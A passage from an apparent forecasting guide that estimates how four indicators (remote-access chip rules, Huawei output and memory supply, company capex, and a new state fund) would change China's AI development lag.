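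5. **Enforcement of the rule on remote access.** If Chinese companies rent 900,000 H100e abroad and lose all of it, the average lag should grow by a little over a month. A developer that loses half its training compute would fall back by about three. The number of licences granted after February 2027 will be the first useful evidence.

6. **Huawei's output and its memory supply.** Twice as much output in 2027 as in 2026 would be worth about one month, compared with no growth. Smuggled memory would help, but only so far. Even with ten times as much of it as all the usable Chinese memory available in 2028, Huawei would make only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

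7. **Company capex.** If a company adds as much compute in a year as it already had, raising that year's budget by 20 percent increases its total by 10 percent and shortens its lag by less than two weeks. When chips are the limit, the right change is close to zero. Reported spending should count for more than new guidance, and an explanation of how much went to training would count for more than either.

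8. **A new state fund.** The announcement alone should not move a forecast of model capability. If the fund later pays a developer that could not have raised the money elsewhere, the forecaster can work out what that developer can buy. For the country as a whole, even the National AI fund's high case is worth less than four days.
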